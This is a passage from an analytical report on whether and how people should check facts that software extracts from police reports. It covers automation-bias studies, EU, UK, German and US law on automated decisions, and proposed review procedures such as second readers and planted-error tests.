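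Most of this evidence concerns predictions, which nobody can check when they make a decision. An officer who sees a low rating can't look up whether the man will attack again, but a reviewer of an extracted fact can read the report and see whether it supports the fact. That should make reviewers better at catching facts that the text contradicts, though none of these studies asked anyone to compare an extracted fact with a police narrative. The reviewer in the UK study of vulnerability labels rejected most of the "uncertain" ones for homelessness, so a person who reads the text can reject a lot of bad output. But nobody checked how many mistakes that reviewer missed.

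This advantage depends on what the reviewer can see. The hotline staff could compare a score with a call, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only six characteristics of each applicant. A police reviewer who gets only a redacted sentence, and can't tell who [PERSON_2] is, is closer to the position of those professionals.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research that complex tasks and time pressure may lead people to rely more on a system. Eticas mentions that during the Covid-19 pandemic, officers with more work reportedly deferred more to VioGén's automatic rating, but it had no data on how this affected the women. The workload is still heavy. *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados* (Baena, 2026) reports that Spain had 109,410 active cases in September 2026. Under the current rules, officers must reassess even the lowest-risk active cases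 within 90 days, which comes to at least 1,200 reassessments a day.

If a system extracts facts correctly 99 times in 100, a reviewer will see long runs of correct entries and may start approving entries by habit. This is plausible, but the studies above do not show it. Their participants judged a limited number of cases and knew that someone was watching.

The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, tells officers that a risk tool's value depends partly on the skill of the people using it, and allows them to override it. But *Risk Assessment Overrides* found that when officers who supervise offenders changed the offenders' risk ratings, the changes did not improve predictions. A force therefore shouldn't treat more overrides as a sign of better review. Experience helps only when it is relevant to the task, so an officer's should be more useful for reading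 a narrative, where it helps to know the local abbreviations, than for predicting a stranger's behaviour.

Reviewers may also take more care if they have to answer for their decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that accountability reduces automation bias. But in the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A sergeant who answers to a commander for the number of cases closed may still approve too many flags.

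The last condition is whether reviewers make up their minds before they see the output. Green and Chen tested this in a second 2019 study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In one version of the task, participants made their own prediction, then saw the algorithm's and could revise theirs. Some versions improved performance, but in every version participants couldn't tell how accurate the algorithm was, didn't rely on it more when it performed better, and showed bias in how they used it.

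*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested giving advice selectively. Participants again predicted first, but the software showed its estimate only when it calculated that the estimate would probably be more accurate than the participant's. This led to better decisions than showing the estimate every time. The experiment again used online workers and predictions about defendants, so the size of the benefit for police reviewers is unknown.

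There is good reason to expect some benefit from having reviewers record their own answer before they see the extracted entry, because the entry may supply an answer that the text lacks. A sergeant who starts with the entry "Park used force on S" can easily read "He was taken to the ground" as confirmation. If the sergeant must first write down who used force, they will have to notice that the sentence doesn't name anyone.

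## When does the law require human review?

Lawmakers have written very few rules about software that extracts facts from police reports. Any duty to have a person check those facts comes mainly from general laws on automated decisions, which regulate how an organisation uses a fact more than how it obtained it. For example, if a sergeant in the European Union works out who took the suspect to the ground, one law applies when that answer is used in a criminal case and another when it is used in Officer Lee's appraisal.

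### Decisions about suspects, victims and witnesses

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680*, usually known as the Law Enforcement Directive, governs how police use personal data to prevent, investigate and prosecute crime. Each member state has to put it into national law. Article 11 requires states to prohibit any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them. A state can pass a law allowing such decisions, but that law must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention.

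Article 11 therefore doesn't oblige anyone to check every extracted fact. If an officer really makes the decision, the prohibition doesn't apply. If software makes it under a law that allows this, a person may have to intervene only when someone asks. The right to ask is of little use to people who don't know that software was involved. Many of the complainants whom VeriPol scored probably didn't know. The directive also lets states delay or withhold information if disclosing it could obstruct an investigation.

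Whether the law requires human review also depends on how the software's output affects the person. Software probably makes a decision that significantly affects someone when it closes their complaint as a victim, or puts them on a list for questioning without an officer's involvement. It makes no decision when it only shows a detective an old burglary report.

Two less well-known articles have more to do with extraction, and they apply even when a person makes every decision. Article 7 requires police to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible, and to check the quality of data as far as practicable before passing it on. A database entry that records a theft but drops the words "C1 reports that" is hard to reconcile with the first requirement. Article 6 requires police to distinguish clearly, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims and witnesses.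 Software that attaches a suspect's actions to the victim's placeholder blurs this distinction.

These rules still apply to a report when placeholders replace the names, because the text contains personal data as long as the force can work out who [PERSON_1] is, for instance from the original report.

### Five wrong matches in every six

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, described in some detail what a human check of automated matches should involve. A human rights group had challenged a system for screening air passengers. Airlines send booking records to a national passenger information unit, whose software compares them with police databases and with fixed criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

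In 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the matches found that at least five of every six people the software identified were wrong matches. Its precision was therefore at most 17%, lower than the 27% in the invented search for knife threats. The court still upheld the system, but read its rules strictly. It reasoned that the system's suitability essentially depends on people checking the results properly.

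Staff at the unit must therefore review each match individually, and may pass it to the police only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion. The unit must give them objective criteria, so that different reviewers treat similar passengers alike, and keep records of both the reviews and the automated processing. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the police must give preference to the reviewer's.

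A passenger must also be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the passenger does sue, the judges must be able to examine the evidence and the criteria behind the decision.

The court also excluded machine-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention or review. One reason was that a reviewer might be unable to find out why such a system had produced a match. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change its own criteria, so it might not fall under this exclusion. But a label alone would still raise the court's concern about opacity, so a fact linked to its evidence would be easier to defend.

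These conditions do not directly bind a police force that extracts facts from its own reports, because the court was interpreting a directive on passenger records. That directive expressly requires a person to review every match, but Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive does not. A defence lawyer could still argue that a check that meets none of the conditions is too weak to count as human involvement.

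### When a ranking is itself the decision

Under Article 9 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), generally applies when police use their data for something other than fighting crime. The GDPR therefore covers appraisals, promotions and most discipline, while the directive covers corruption investigations. A single search of staff records can fall under both laws. The Metropolitan Police's April operation would have done so in an EU country, because it led to arrests and also to cases about working from home.

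Article 22 of the GDPR, reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis for judging staff, because an officer can't easily refuse a request from the chief. Where an employer relies on a contract or consent, the officer has at least the right to give their view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

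A department could try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce the ranking and a commander sign the result. The CJEU considered a similar arrangement in *Case C-634/21* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it disclosed her score but cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which factors it used and how it weighted them. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

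The court applied a three-part test. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated its score automatically, and according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score was therefore itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

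On a narrower reading, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to give her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't have done so because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

A company that sells a police force a ranking of its officers would be in much the same position as SCHUFA if commanders acted on nearly every ranking. It is less certain that the judgment covers a force that ranks its own officers. The court stressed the risk of a gap in legal protection when three parties are involved, and a force that holds both the formula and the personnel file can't claim to lack the explanation. But the broad meaning of "decision" doesn't depend on how many organisations take part.

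Commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the court used the German court's description of what lenders do, so it didn't have to measure for itself how "strongly" they relied on the score. A police case would be harder, because a high acceptance rate, like the one reported for VioGén, doesn't show whether anyone checked the output. A force that wants to show that its commanders made the decisions themselves needs records of what they read and which flags they rejected.

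The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in late 2025, but the existing text remains in force.

### How one tool changes class

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) adds rules that depend on a system's intended use. The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive still apply. Among permitted systems, those classed as high-risk face the strictest duties. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including most of the uses that matter to police.

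A system with a listed use can still stay out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions, and meets one of four conditions. One condition is that it performs only "a narrow procedural task". Recital 53, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the example of a system that turns unstructured data into structured data, which closely describes extraction. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding.

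The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, reliability or behaviour. Recording that Lee took S to the ground on 4 May doesn't evaluate Lee. But a system is almost certainly profiling Lee and Park if it adds up their takedowns and compares the totals to judge how forceful each officer is.

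The same extraction software could therefore fall into different classes in an EU police force:

| Purpose of the output | Place in Annex III | Can it avoid the high-risk class? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting burglaries by point of entry | None | It isn't in the class to begin with |
| Arranging the facts of one case for a detective | Possibly point 6, on law enforcement | Perhaps, if it doesn't profile anyone or influence the decision |
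| Assessing whether evidence is reliable | Point 6 | Very unlikely, because it influences the investigation |
| Estimating someone's risk of becoming a victim | Point 6 | No, if it evaluates that person from their data |
| Ranking officers or evaluating their performance | Point 4, on employment | No, because it profiles them |

Using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime is illegal, rather than classed as high-risk, if the prediction is based only on profiling or on the person's character traits. This ban has applied since February 2025.

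Software that uses hand-written rules can still fall under the Act. A list of technologies the EU added this year includes expert systems and knowledge-based systems, terms that describe much of the Rochester design.

In May 2026 the European Commission explained how it interprets these rules in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Law firms' summaries suggest that a police force couldn't rely on the extraction example once it used the extracted facts to rank officers. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly, and a tool loses them if it is part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* adds that dividing a system into modules doesn't help. A supplier couldn't keep extraction exempt by selling it separately from ranking if the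 force uses the two together.

Having a person make the final decision doesn't remove the high-risk label either. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a recruitment tool that only supports a human recruiter. Article 22 of the GDPR is different, because its prohibition doesn't cover decisions with real human involvement. The draft guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

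A police force can also turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one by using it for something new. Under Article 25, the force then takes on the duties of the system's provider, the company or body that put it on the market. The original provider normally has to help, for instance by sharing technical documents and known faults. But under the 2026 amendment it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. A European developer who published a warning like Rochester's might want to word it more firmly, because "without human review" suggests that ranking officers is acceptable after a review.

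### Oversight duties that start in December 2027

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. For extraction, this should rule out an interface that shows officers' totals with no way to open the reports behind them. The Act requires two people to verify a match only for certain systems that identify people by their face or body, so one sergeant can review an extracted fact.

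Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to the organisation that uses the system, here the police force. The force must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Police Federation complained that it learned about the Met's use of Palantir only afterwards. Had such a rule applied in London, the Met would have had to tell it beforehand.

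The two articles make someone responsible for oversight, but they don't require a person to read every flagged report, and they set no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. A police force could comply even if its trained reviewers approved a third of the false flags.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union adopted an amendment postponing them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Systems already in use on that date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that starts ranking officers in November 2027 could therefore do so for more than two and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 apply, unless the system's design changes significantly first. The GDPR and the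 Law Enforcement Directive already apply, so they would cover that period.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The EU laws use the word "solely" without defining how much a person has to do. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 partly defines the term. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision came from profiling. These rules have been in force since February 2026.

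The Act also removed the general prohibition. A British organisation can now let software alone take most significant decisions, provided that it gives people certain safeguards. Separate versions of the rules cover police work on crime and everything else, including the management of officers:

| | Managing officers | Police work on crime |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rules are | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Data Protection Act 2018, sections 50A to 50D |
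| Effects that count | Legal or similarly significant | Adverse legal or similarly significant adverse effects |
| Safeguards for the person | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention, and a way to contest it | The same, with exceptions |
| Sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Stricter limits on solely automated decisions | Explicit consent, or a law that requires or authorises the decision |

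The exceptions in the right-hand column let police withhold the safeguards when necessary, for example to protect an investigation. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is the closest British law comes to requiring a review that nobody has requested. But the review happens after the decision, so the police may already have acted on a wrong fact.

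The limits on sensitive data will probably matter in practice, because police narratives often mention injuries, mental illness or ethnicity. A force would need a stronger legal basis to let software alone decide which callers receive a welfare visit if the software used extracted signs of mental ill health than if it used only the type of offence. Officers' sickness records raise the same problem. CMS's *Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) also warns about discrimination when software uses a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Frequent sick leave can be a sign of disability, and British equality law protects disabled officers whether a person or a program counted the absences against them.

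It is still fairly unsettled what counts as "meaningful" involvement. A sergeant who reads Park's and Lee's reports and can reject the flag clearly has meaningful involvement, while one who clicks "approve" on 200 names in ten minutes probably doesn't. Many reviewers will fall in between, such as one who reads the linked sentence but not the rest of the narrative. Ministers can make regulations that specify what counts.

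British forces can't dismiss an officer for misconduct on a score alone, because the police conduct regulations provide for an investigation and a hearing. Officers have fewer protections against less formal consequences. A commander might use a ranking to decide whom to move to another team or watch more closely. The officer would have to show that the effect was significant, and might not know the ranking existed.

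### Germany's limits on the analysis itself

Careful human review can't make up for a search that the police had no right to carry out. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled along these lines on 16 February 2023, in a case about laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police combine separate databases and search them for connections between people, places and events. Police in Hesse were already doing this with Palantir software.

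The court accepted that police may use such analysis, but it found both laws unconstitutional because they allowed it too easily. The German constitution protects people's right to control information about themselves. Combining records interferes with this right in a new way, because it can produce knowledge about a person that no single record contains. The court was concerned that an analysis could draw witnesses, complainants and others into an investigation when they had given police no reason to suspect them.

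How much justification the police need depends on the data and the method. A simple search of a small set of records requires less than an open-ended search of everything the police hold. The police may use the most intrusive kinds of analysis only when there is a sufficiently specific danger to something especially important, such as a person's life or freedom. Self-learning software and programs that assess how dangerous a person is are more intrusive than a program that finds matching records. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse use its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023. Hesse amended its law that summer.

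Extraction enlarges the problem the court addressed, although the judgment didn't concern extraction itself. Narratives that only a human could read become searchable, along with every neighbour and passer-by the officer mentioned. Under the court's reasoning, a German state would have to limit which narratives the software can search, and for what purpose, before considering who should check the results.

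### The American patchwork

No general US federal law gives people a right to human review when software helps the police make decisions about them. A 2025 White House memorandum requires federal agencies to ensure human oversight of high-impact AI, but it doesn't bind city police departments.

California and Utah require an officer to review a police report that AI helped write, vouch for it, and disclose that AI was used. California departments must also keep the first AI draft. These laws apply to the text that extraction software would later read, but they don't require anyone to check the facts the software extracts. Illinois requires employers, including public ones, to notify workers when they use AI for decisions such as promotion or discipline, and bans uses that discriminate. It doesn't require a person to review the result.

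The Constitution is the main protection for members of the public. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone and probable cause to arrest them, so an officer who acts on an extracted fact may later have to justify the stop or arrest to a judge. Even then, the consequences of a mistake can be small for the police. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers in Alabama arrested a man because a database still listed a warrant that a court had withdrawn months earlier, and they found drugs and a gun. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use this evidence because the record-keeping error was isolated negligence, but it suggested that reckless or systematic errors might be treated differently. A department that used software without checks, knowing it was often wrong about people, would be closer to reckless or systematic error.

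Being on a list may not by itself give someone a right to a hearing. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Kentucky sent shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man who had never been convicted of shoplifting. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone didn't entitle him to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Someone whom software wrongly labels a suspect would probably have to show a more concrete loss, such as an arrest or a lost job.

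Courts have also allowed scores in sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score with a secret formula, on two conditions. The score had to come with a written warning about its limits, and judges could not treat it as the deciding factor. The second condition is a rule about human judgement, and it is hard to enforce because a judge can mention other reasons and still rely mostly on the score.

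Many police officers have stronger protection than the people they arrest. A public employee who can be dismissed only for cause has a property interest in the job, so due process applies to dismissal. Under *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), before dismissing such an employee, the employer must state the charges, explain the evidence, and let the employee respond. An officer accused on the basis of 18 extracted takedowns could respond that Lee carried out one of them.

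A right to respond to a score means little if nobody can check it. Teachers in Houston made this argument when their school district used secret software to score them by their pupils' test results. In 2017 a federal judge found that they had no meaningful way to verify their scores and let their due process claim go to trial, and the district then settled. One trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a police ranking would raise the same objection if the supplier refused to show how it counted. Linking each fact to its evidence in the police report would help to answer that objection, since the officer could at least read the sentences behind the total.

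Many union contracts go further and allow an officer to take discipline to an outside arbitrator, who can ask whether the department had just cause and overturn its decision. Several states also have laws on how a department may investigate its officers. Whether a department must negotiate with the union before it introduces a ranking depends on state law and on what the ranking is for.

New York's highest court ruled in 2023 that Rochester couldn't give a civilian board the power to discipline police officers, because police discipline there is a subject for collective bargaining. If the police department wanted to use extracted facts to discipline officers, it would probably have to negotiate at least part of the procedure with their union. The suspects, victims and witnesses in the same reports would have no part in those negotiations.

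## What would make human review of extracted facts effective?

Most laws that require human review specify little about what the reviewer must do. One proposal is to choose a competent reviewer and give them the power to say no. Another is to make the police force prove, before it uses the software, that its reviewers catch mistakes. Some critics would also forbid certain uses even if the review were excellent.

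### Trust the reviewer, test the reviewer, or ban the use

Any review by a person would satisfy the literal wording of the Rochester warning. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives examples of American agencies and courts defending risk scores by pointing to human review. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff use a risk score, stressed that supervisors have full discretion over which calls to investigate. Indiana's Supreme Court let judges use risk scores in sentencing and deferred to "the sound discernment and discretion of trial judges". The reasoning is that an experienced person can see unusual features of a case that are missing from the software's inputs.

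Data protection authorities accept this reasoning but want the review to be real. Under EU guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, an organisation can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. Under similar British guidance, reviewers were not to apply a system's recommendations "routinely", according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The Dutch authority published guidelines in July 2025. They contain questions about people, technology, design, process and governance, as Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains. Reviewers should also consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released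 whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, so someone reviewing a flag about force would need to read more than the sentence the software cites.

Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Those seven don't define "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to overrule the software, understand it, and weigh everything relevant. Green argues that research gives little support to any of these safeguards. People often overrule software when it is right, explanations can make them trust wrong outputs more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

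In Green's view, a weak review can be worse than useless, because it reassures the public and shifts the blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, later blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the detective, since they had chosen to use the system.

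Green would therefore require an agency to show in writing, before using software, that it is suitable for the decision and that people can oversee it. Researchers would test the human review first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan.

This argument is weaker for extracted facts than for predictions. One of Green's main reasons is that governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, and then ask people to check them. Extraction software reads faster than a sergeant, but not necessarily better. The point about blame still applies. If a sergeant had one minute to check a flag and approved a mistake, the department could easily blame the sergeant instead of the time limit.

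Proposals for bans start from a different objection. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that reviewers can't fix a system that is scientifically unreliable or violates fundamental rights. The EDPS also argues that employers should reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright. Green would ban police facial recognition, and warns that better review could make an unjust system harder to oppose.

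A British workshop gives some idea of which police uses of AI people might accept. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 15 people from the police, 11 community representatives and four academics for a day. Mixed groups rated the risk of 13 uses of AI, with a focus on racial bias. Not every group rated every use, and one group rated a use as between low and medium risk.

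| Use | Low | Low to medium | Medium | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying, analysing or summarising reports | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Finding officer misconduct in body-camera video | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The groups objected to predicting reoffending at all, so a better reviewer wouldn't have changed their minds. They were more open to searching video for misconduct, which adds accountability without replacing work people already do. Of the 13 uses, this is the closest to flagging officers from their reports.

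Jorgensen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as community approval. They recruited mainly through people involved in a police plan to reduce racial disparities, so the study left out anyone who refuses to work with the police. The police participants may not represent patrol officers either. But the groups' reasons are useful, because participants asked whether each tool would work and whom it would benefit before they considered safeguards. Participants also complained that people propose human review without explaining how it would work.

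Evidence can largely settle whether to trust reviewers or test them first, and a police force could gather it for its own software with a few hundred test flags, though this wouldn't settle whether the police should be scoring people at all. The Dutch data protection authority moved towards testing in August 2025, when it asked the tax administration for a plan to test its selection tools against the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

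The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against putting a system into use if people must often intervene to prevent harm. The invented knife-threat software would fail this test because it raises many false flags. This advice seems too strict for a search tool, where nothing happens until someone reads the report, but reasonable for flags that go straight into a person's file.

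Neither the EDPS nor Green specifically proposes a ban on ranking officers by extracted facts. The best argument for such a ban is that reviewing Park's flags can't reveal what the software missed in Lee's reports. But a ban would also remove a way to find officers whom friendly supervisors protect. So a department might instead use the flags to choose which reports to read, and never publish a ranking.

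### One flag from approval to correction

Suppose a department's software processes report 114, which mentions Park, Lee and the bystander Cole and ends "He was taken to the ground." The software produces the flag "officer used force, report 114" and attaches it to Park. None of the guidance describes a complete procedure for checking such a flag, but together it covers most of the steps.

| Step | Where the idea comes from | Evidence that it helps | Main cost |
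|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the department may use the flag this way | Green and the EDPS | Neither cites a trial | Delay, and sometimes a refusal |
| Read the cited sentence and the full original report | Srbinovska and colleagues provide the link, and Dutch guidance asks for all relevant factors | Indirect, from hotline staff who could consult other records | About a minute, and access to names |
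| Confirm who acted | The gaps in the Rochester results | Untested | Little, unless the text is unclear |
| Consult video and other records | The same Dutch guidance | Eleven officers corrected their reports after watching video | Probably the most staff time |
| Have someone else judge the report without seeing the flag | The EDPS, which describes the parts separately | Experiments on judging first, mostly with online workers | A second reading |
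| Let the person reply | The EDPS, which asks for appeals | No trial cited | Time, and the risk of alerting a suspect |
| Record the reasons | The EDPS | No trial cited | A few minutes of writing |
| Correct the entry and everything derived from it | Data protection law | No trial cited | A record of where each fact went |

The department must approve the purpose of the flag before anyone opens report 114. Green would ask how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the software is. Establishing who took a man to the ground requires little discretion, but deciding whether the force was excessive requires a great deal. Green would leave a decision entirely to people if it requires a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy. The flag can therefore prompt a sergeant to read the report, but it shouldn't count as evidence that Park used too much force.

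Green suggests that city departments follow the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under a 2018 ordinance, departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval. A police department could do the same for extraction and list each approved use, so that nobody could later discipline an officer using a flag approved for training.

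The reviewer next opens the cited sentence, "He was taken to the ground", and sees that it doesn't name an officer. The full original report identifies [PERSON_2] as Lee, but it doesn't name the officer who acted either. The review form therefore needs an option such as "not stated in the report". Without it, the reviewer must approve a guess or deny that anyone used force. Reviewers might need this option often, since the Rochester software usually didn't identify who had acted.

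The EDPS checklist recommends showing a confidence score with each output. A score could do harm for this flag, because a score like Rochester's can be high even when the actor is wrong or missing. The department could hide the score until the reviewer has answered.

Video may show what the text leaves out, but participants in the workshop run by Jorgensen and colleagues noted that cameras are sometimes off, that officers can use them selectively, and that supervisors may lack time to review footage. If video of this incident exists, it shows Lee taking the suspect down. The use of force was real, so the reviewer has to move it from Park's record to Lee's. Lee too should get a chance to reply before the change has consequences.

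### What a second reader adds

The EDPS says a second reviewer can either check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case at the same time, with neither knowing the other's opinion. Working separately reduces the influence of the first opinion. The EDPS also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's output, and its checklist recommends independent reviewers for high-stakes decisions such as disciplinary proceedings.

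The department could give report 114 to someone who hasn't seen the flag and ask, "Does the text make clear who used force, and on whom?" It should mix flagged reports with unflagged ones, so that the reviewer can't infer from receiving a report that the software flagged it.

The benefit depends on whether the readers make the same mistakes. Let *m* be the share of false flags that each reader accepts, and *ρ* the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The chance that both accept a false flag is

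$$P = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

Take the 670 flags for knife threats, 490 of them false. Each reader keeps 95% of the true flags and rejects 80% of the false ones, and a flag survives only if both accept it. If the same correlation applies to their decisions on true flags, the results are:

| Readers | True flags left | False flags left | Share still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 171 | 98 | 36% |
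| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 162 | 20 | 11% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 167 | 59 | 26% |
| Two, with identical mistakes | 171 | 98 | 36% |

Hiding the software's flag from both readers should make their errors less correlated, because the flag can no longer lead them to the same wrong answer. But two officers may still make the same assumption, such as that "he" is the suspect. A reader from outside the police might question that assumption, but would know fewer local abbreviations.

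The order of the steps also affects how long the review takes. Suppose a reading takes a minute and video, replies and written reasons take another 50 minutes per flag. Putting all 670 flags through every step, with two readings each, would take about 580 hours. If only the flags that both readers accept go on to the slower steps, the total falls to about 210 hours at a correlation of 0.5. The saving would be smaller in practice, because reports like 114, where the readers agree that someone used force but can't tell who, would also have to go on to the slower steps.

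Even 210 hours of work is a lot for software meant to save time. One participant in the study by Jorgensen and colleagues asked about AI transcription, "how much time is being saved if everything is being checked over?" Extraction saves time by leaving some reports unread, and any events the software missed in those reports go unnoticed.

### Replies, reasons and corrections

Park could probably have cleared up report 114 in one sentence. Green objects to systems that make people ask for a review after a decision has harmed them, since many don't know they can ask or lack the means. The department should therefore ask Park before it acts on the flag. It could also ask the man who was taken to the ground, who might say that Lee grabbed the wrong person. Either account could be self-serving, so the reviewer should compare both with the video. When a flag concerns a suspect in an open investigation,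 the police may have good reason to wait before asking the suspect about it.

Some American agencies require staff to justify any override of a risk score in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green lists this as a practice researchers should evaluate. It could easily lead reviewers to approve flags they should reject, because rejecting a flag would take much more work than approving it. A better rule would require a short reason for either choice, such as "sentence names no officer, video shows Lee".

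The department has to correct more than the entry for report 114. If it has already added the takedown to Park's yearly total, that total is wrong too, and so is any ranking or warning based on it. Srbinovska and colleagues link each fact back to its sentence, but a correction also needs links from the fact to every total, letter and file that used it. The EDPS checklist has no item for this. European police must already notify anyone they have sent incorrect personal data to, and they can do so reliably only if they know where the data went. The department should also keep the old entry, marked as wrong, in case a court or Park later asks what happened.

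The reviewer should also find out why the software chose Park. The EDPS checklist calls for investigating the root causes of a failure instead of looking for someone to blame. If the software fills in the report's writer whenever a sentence doesn't name an officer, it may have made the same mistake in hundreds of other entries.

### Testing the people who check

At airports, software called Threat Image Projection adds fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends similar tests, with planted errors, to keep reviewers alert when real mistakes are rare. A police department could take a report that clearly names Lee, add an incorrect flag for Park, and see whether the reviewer rejects the flag. The department would have to remove the flag before anyone counted it.

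Measuring a reviewer's performance takes many planted errors. If a sergeant catches 16 out of 20, the standard 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 56% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. Reviewers would have to catch about 150 planted errors in a row to show that they reject at least 98% of false flags, roughly the rate needed in the knife-threat example. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, including claims that a witness withdraws later in the report.

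Planted flags don't show what the software missed, so someone also has to read unflagged reports. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate and recommends including a mix of outcomes. In the knife-threat example, a 10% sample of the unflagged narratives would be 933. Reading them would take about 16 hours and turn up around two of the 20 missed threats. Sampling therefore helps to estimate how much the software misses, but it finds few of the individual cases.

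Comparing officers requires much larger samples. If the software missed a use of force in each of eight reports by Lee, a random tenth of Lee's unflagged reports has about a 43% chance of including none of the eight. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is higher. It also warns that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, and that it doesn't help people whose cases nobody selects.

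The department should track how often each reviewer rejects flags, but these rates are informative only if flags are assigned to reviewers at random. Suppose one sergeant rejects 70% of a large random batch and another rejects 30% of a similar batch. Whatever the true share of false flags, their error rates add up to at least 40%, so at least one sergeant is wrong at least 20% of the time, though the rates don't show which one. Green also recommends checking overrides for racial disparities, which could reveal a sergeant who gives officers of one ethnicity the benefit of the doubt more often.

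The EDPS checklist includes override frequency among possible performance measures. It also recommends a maximum number of cases per shift, no other tasks during review, and regular rotation between tasks. These workload limits seem more useful than a target for overrides.

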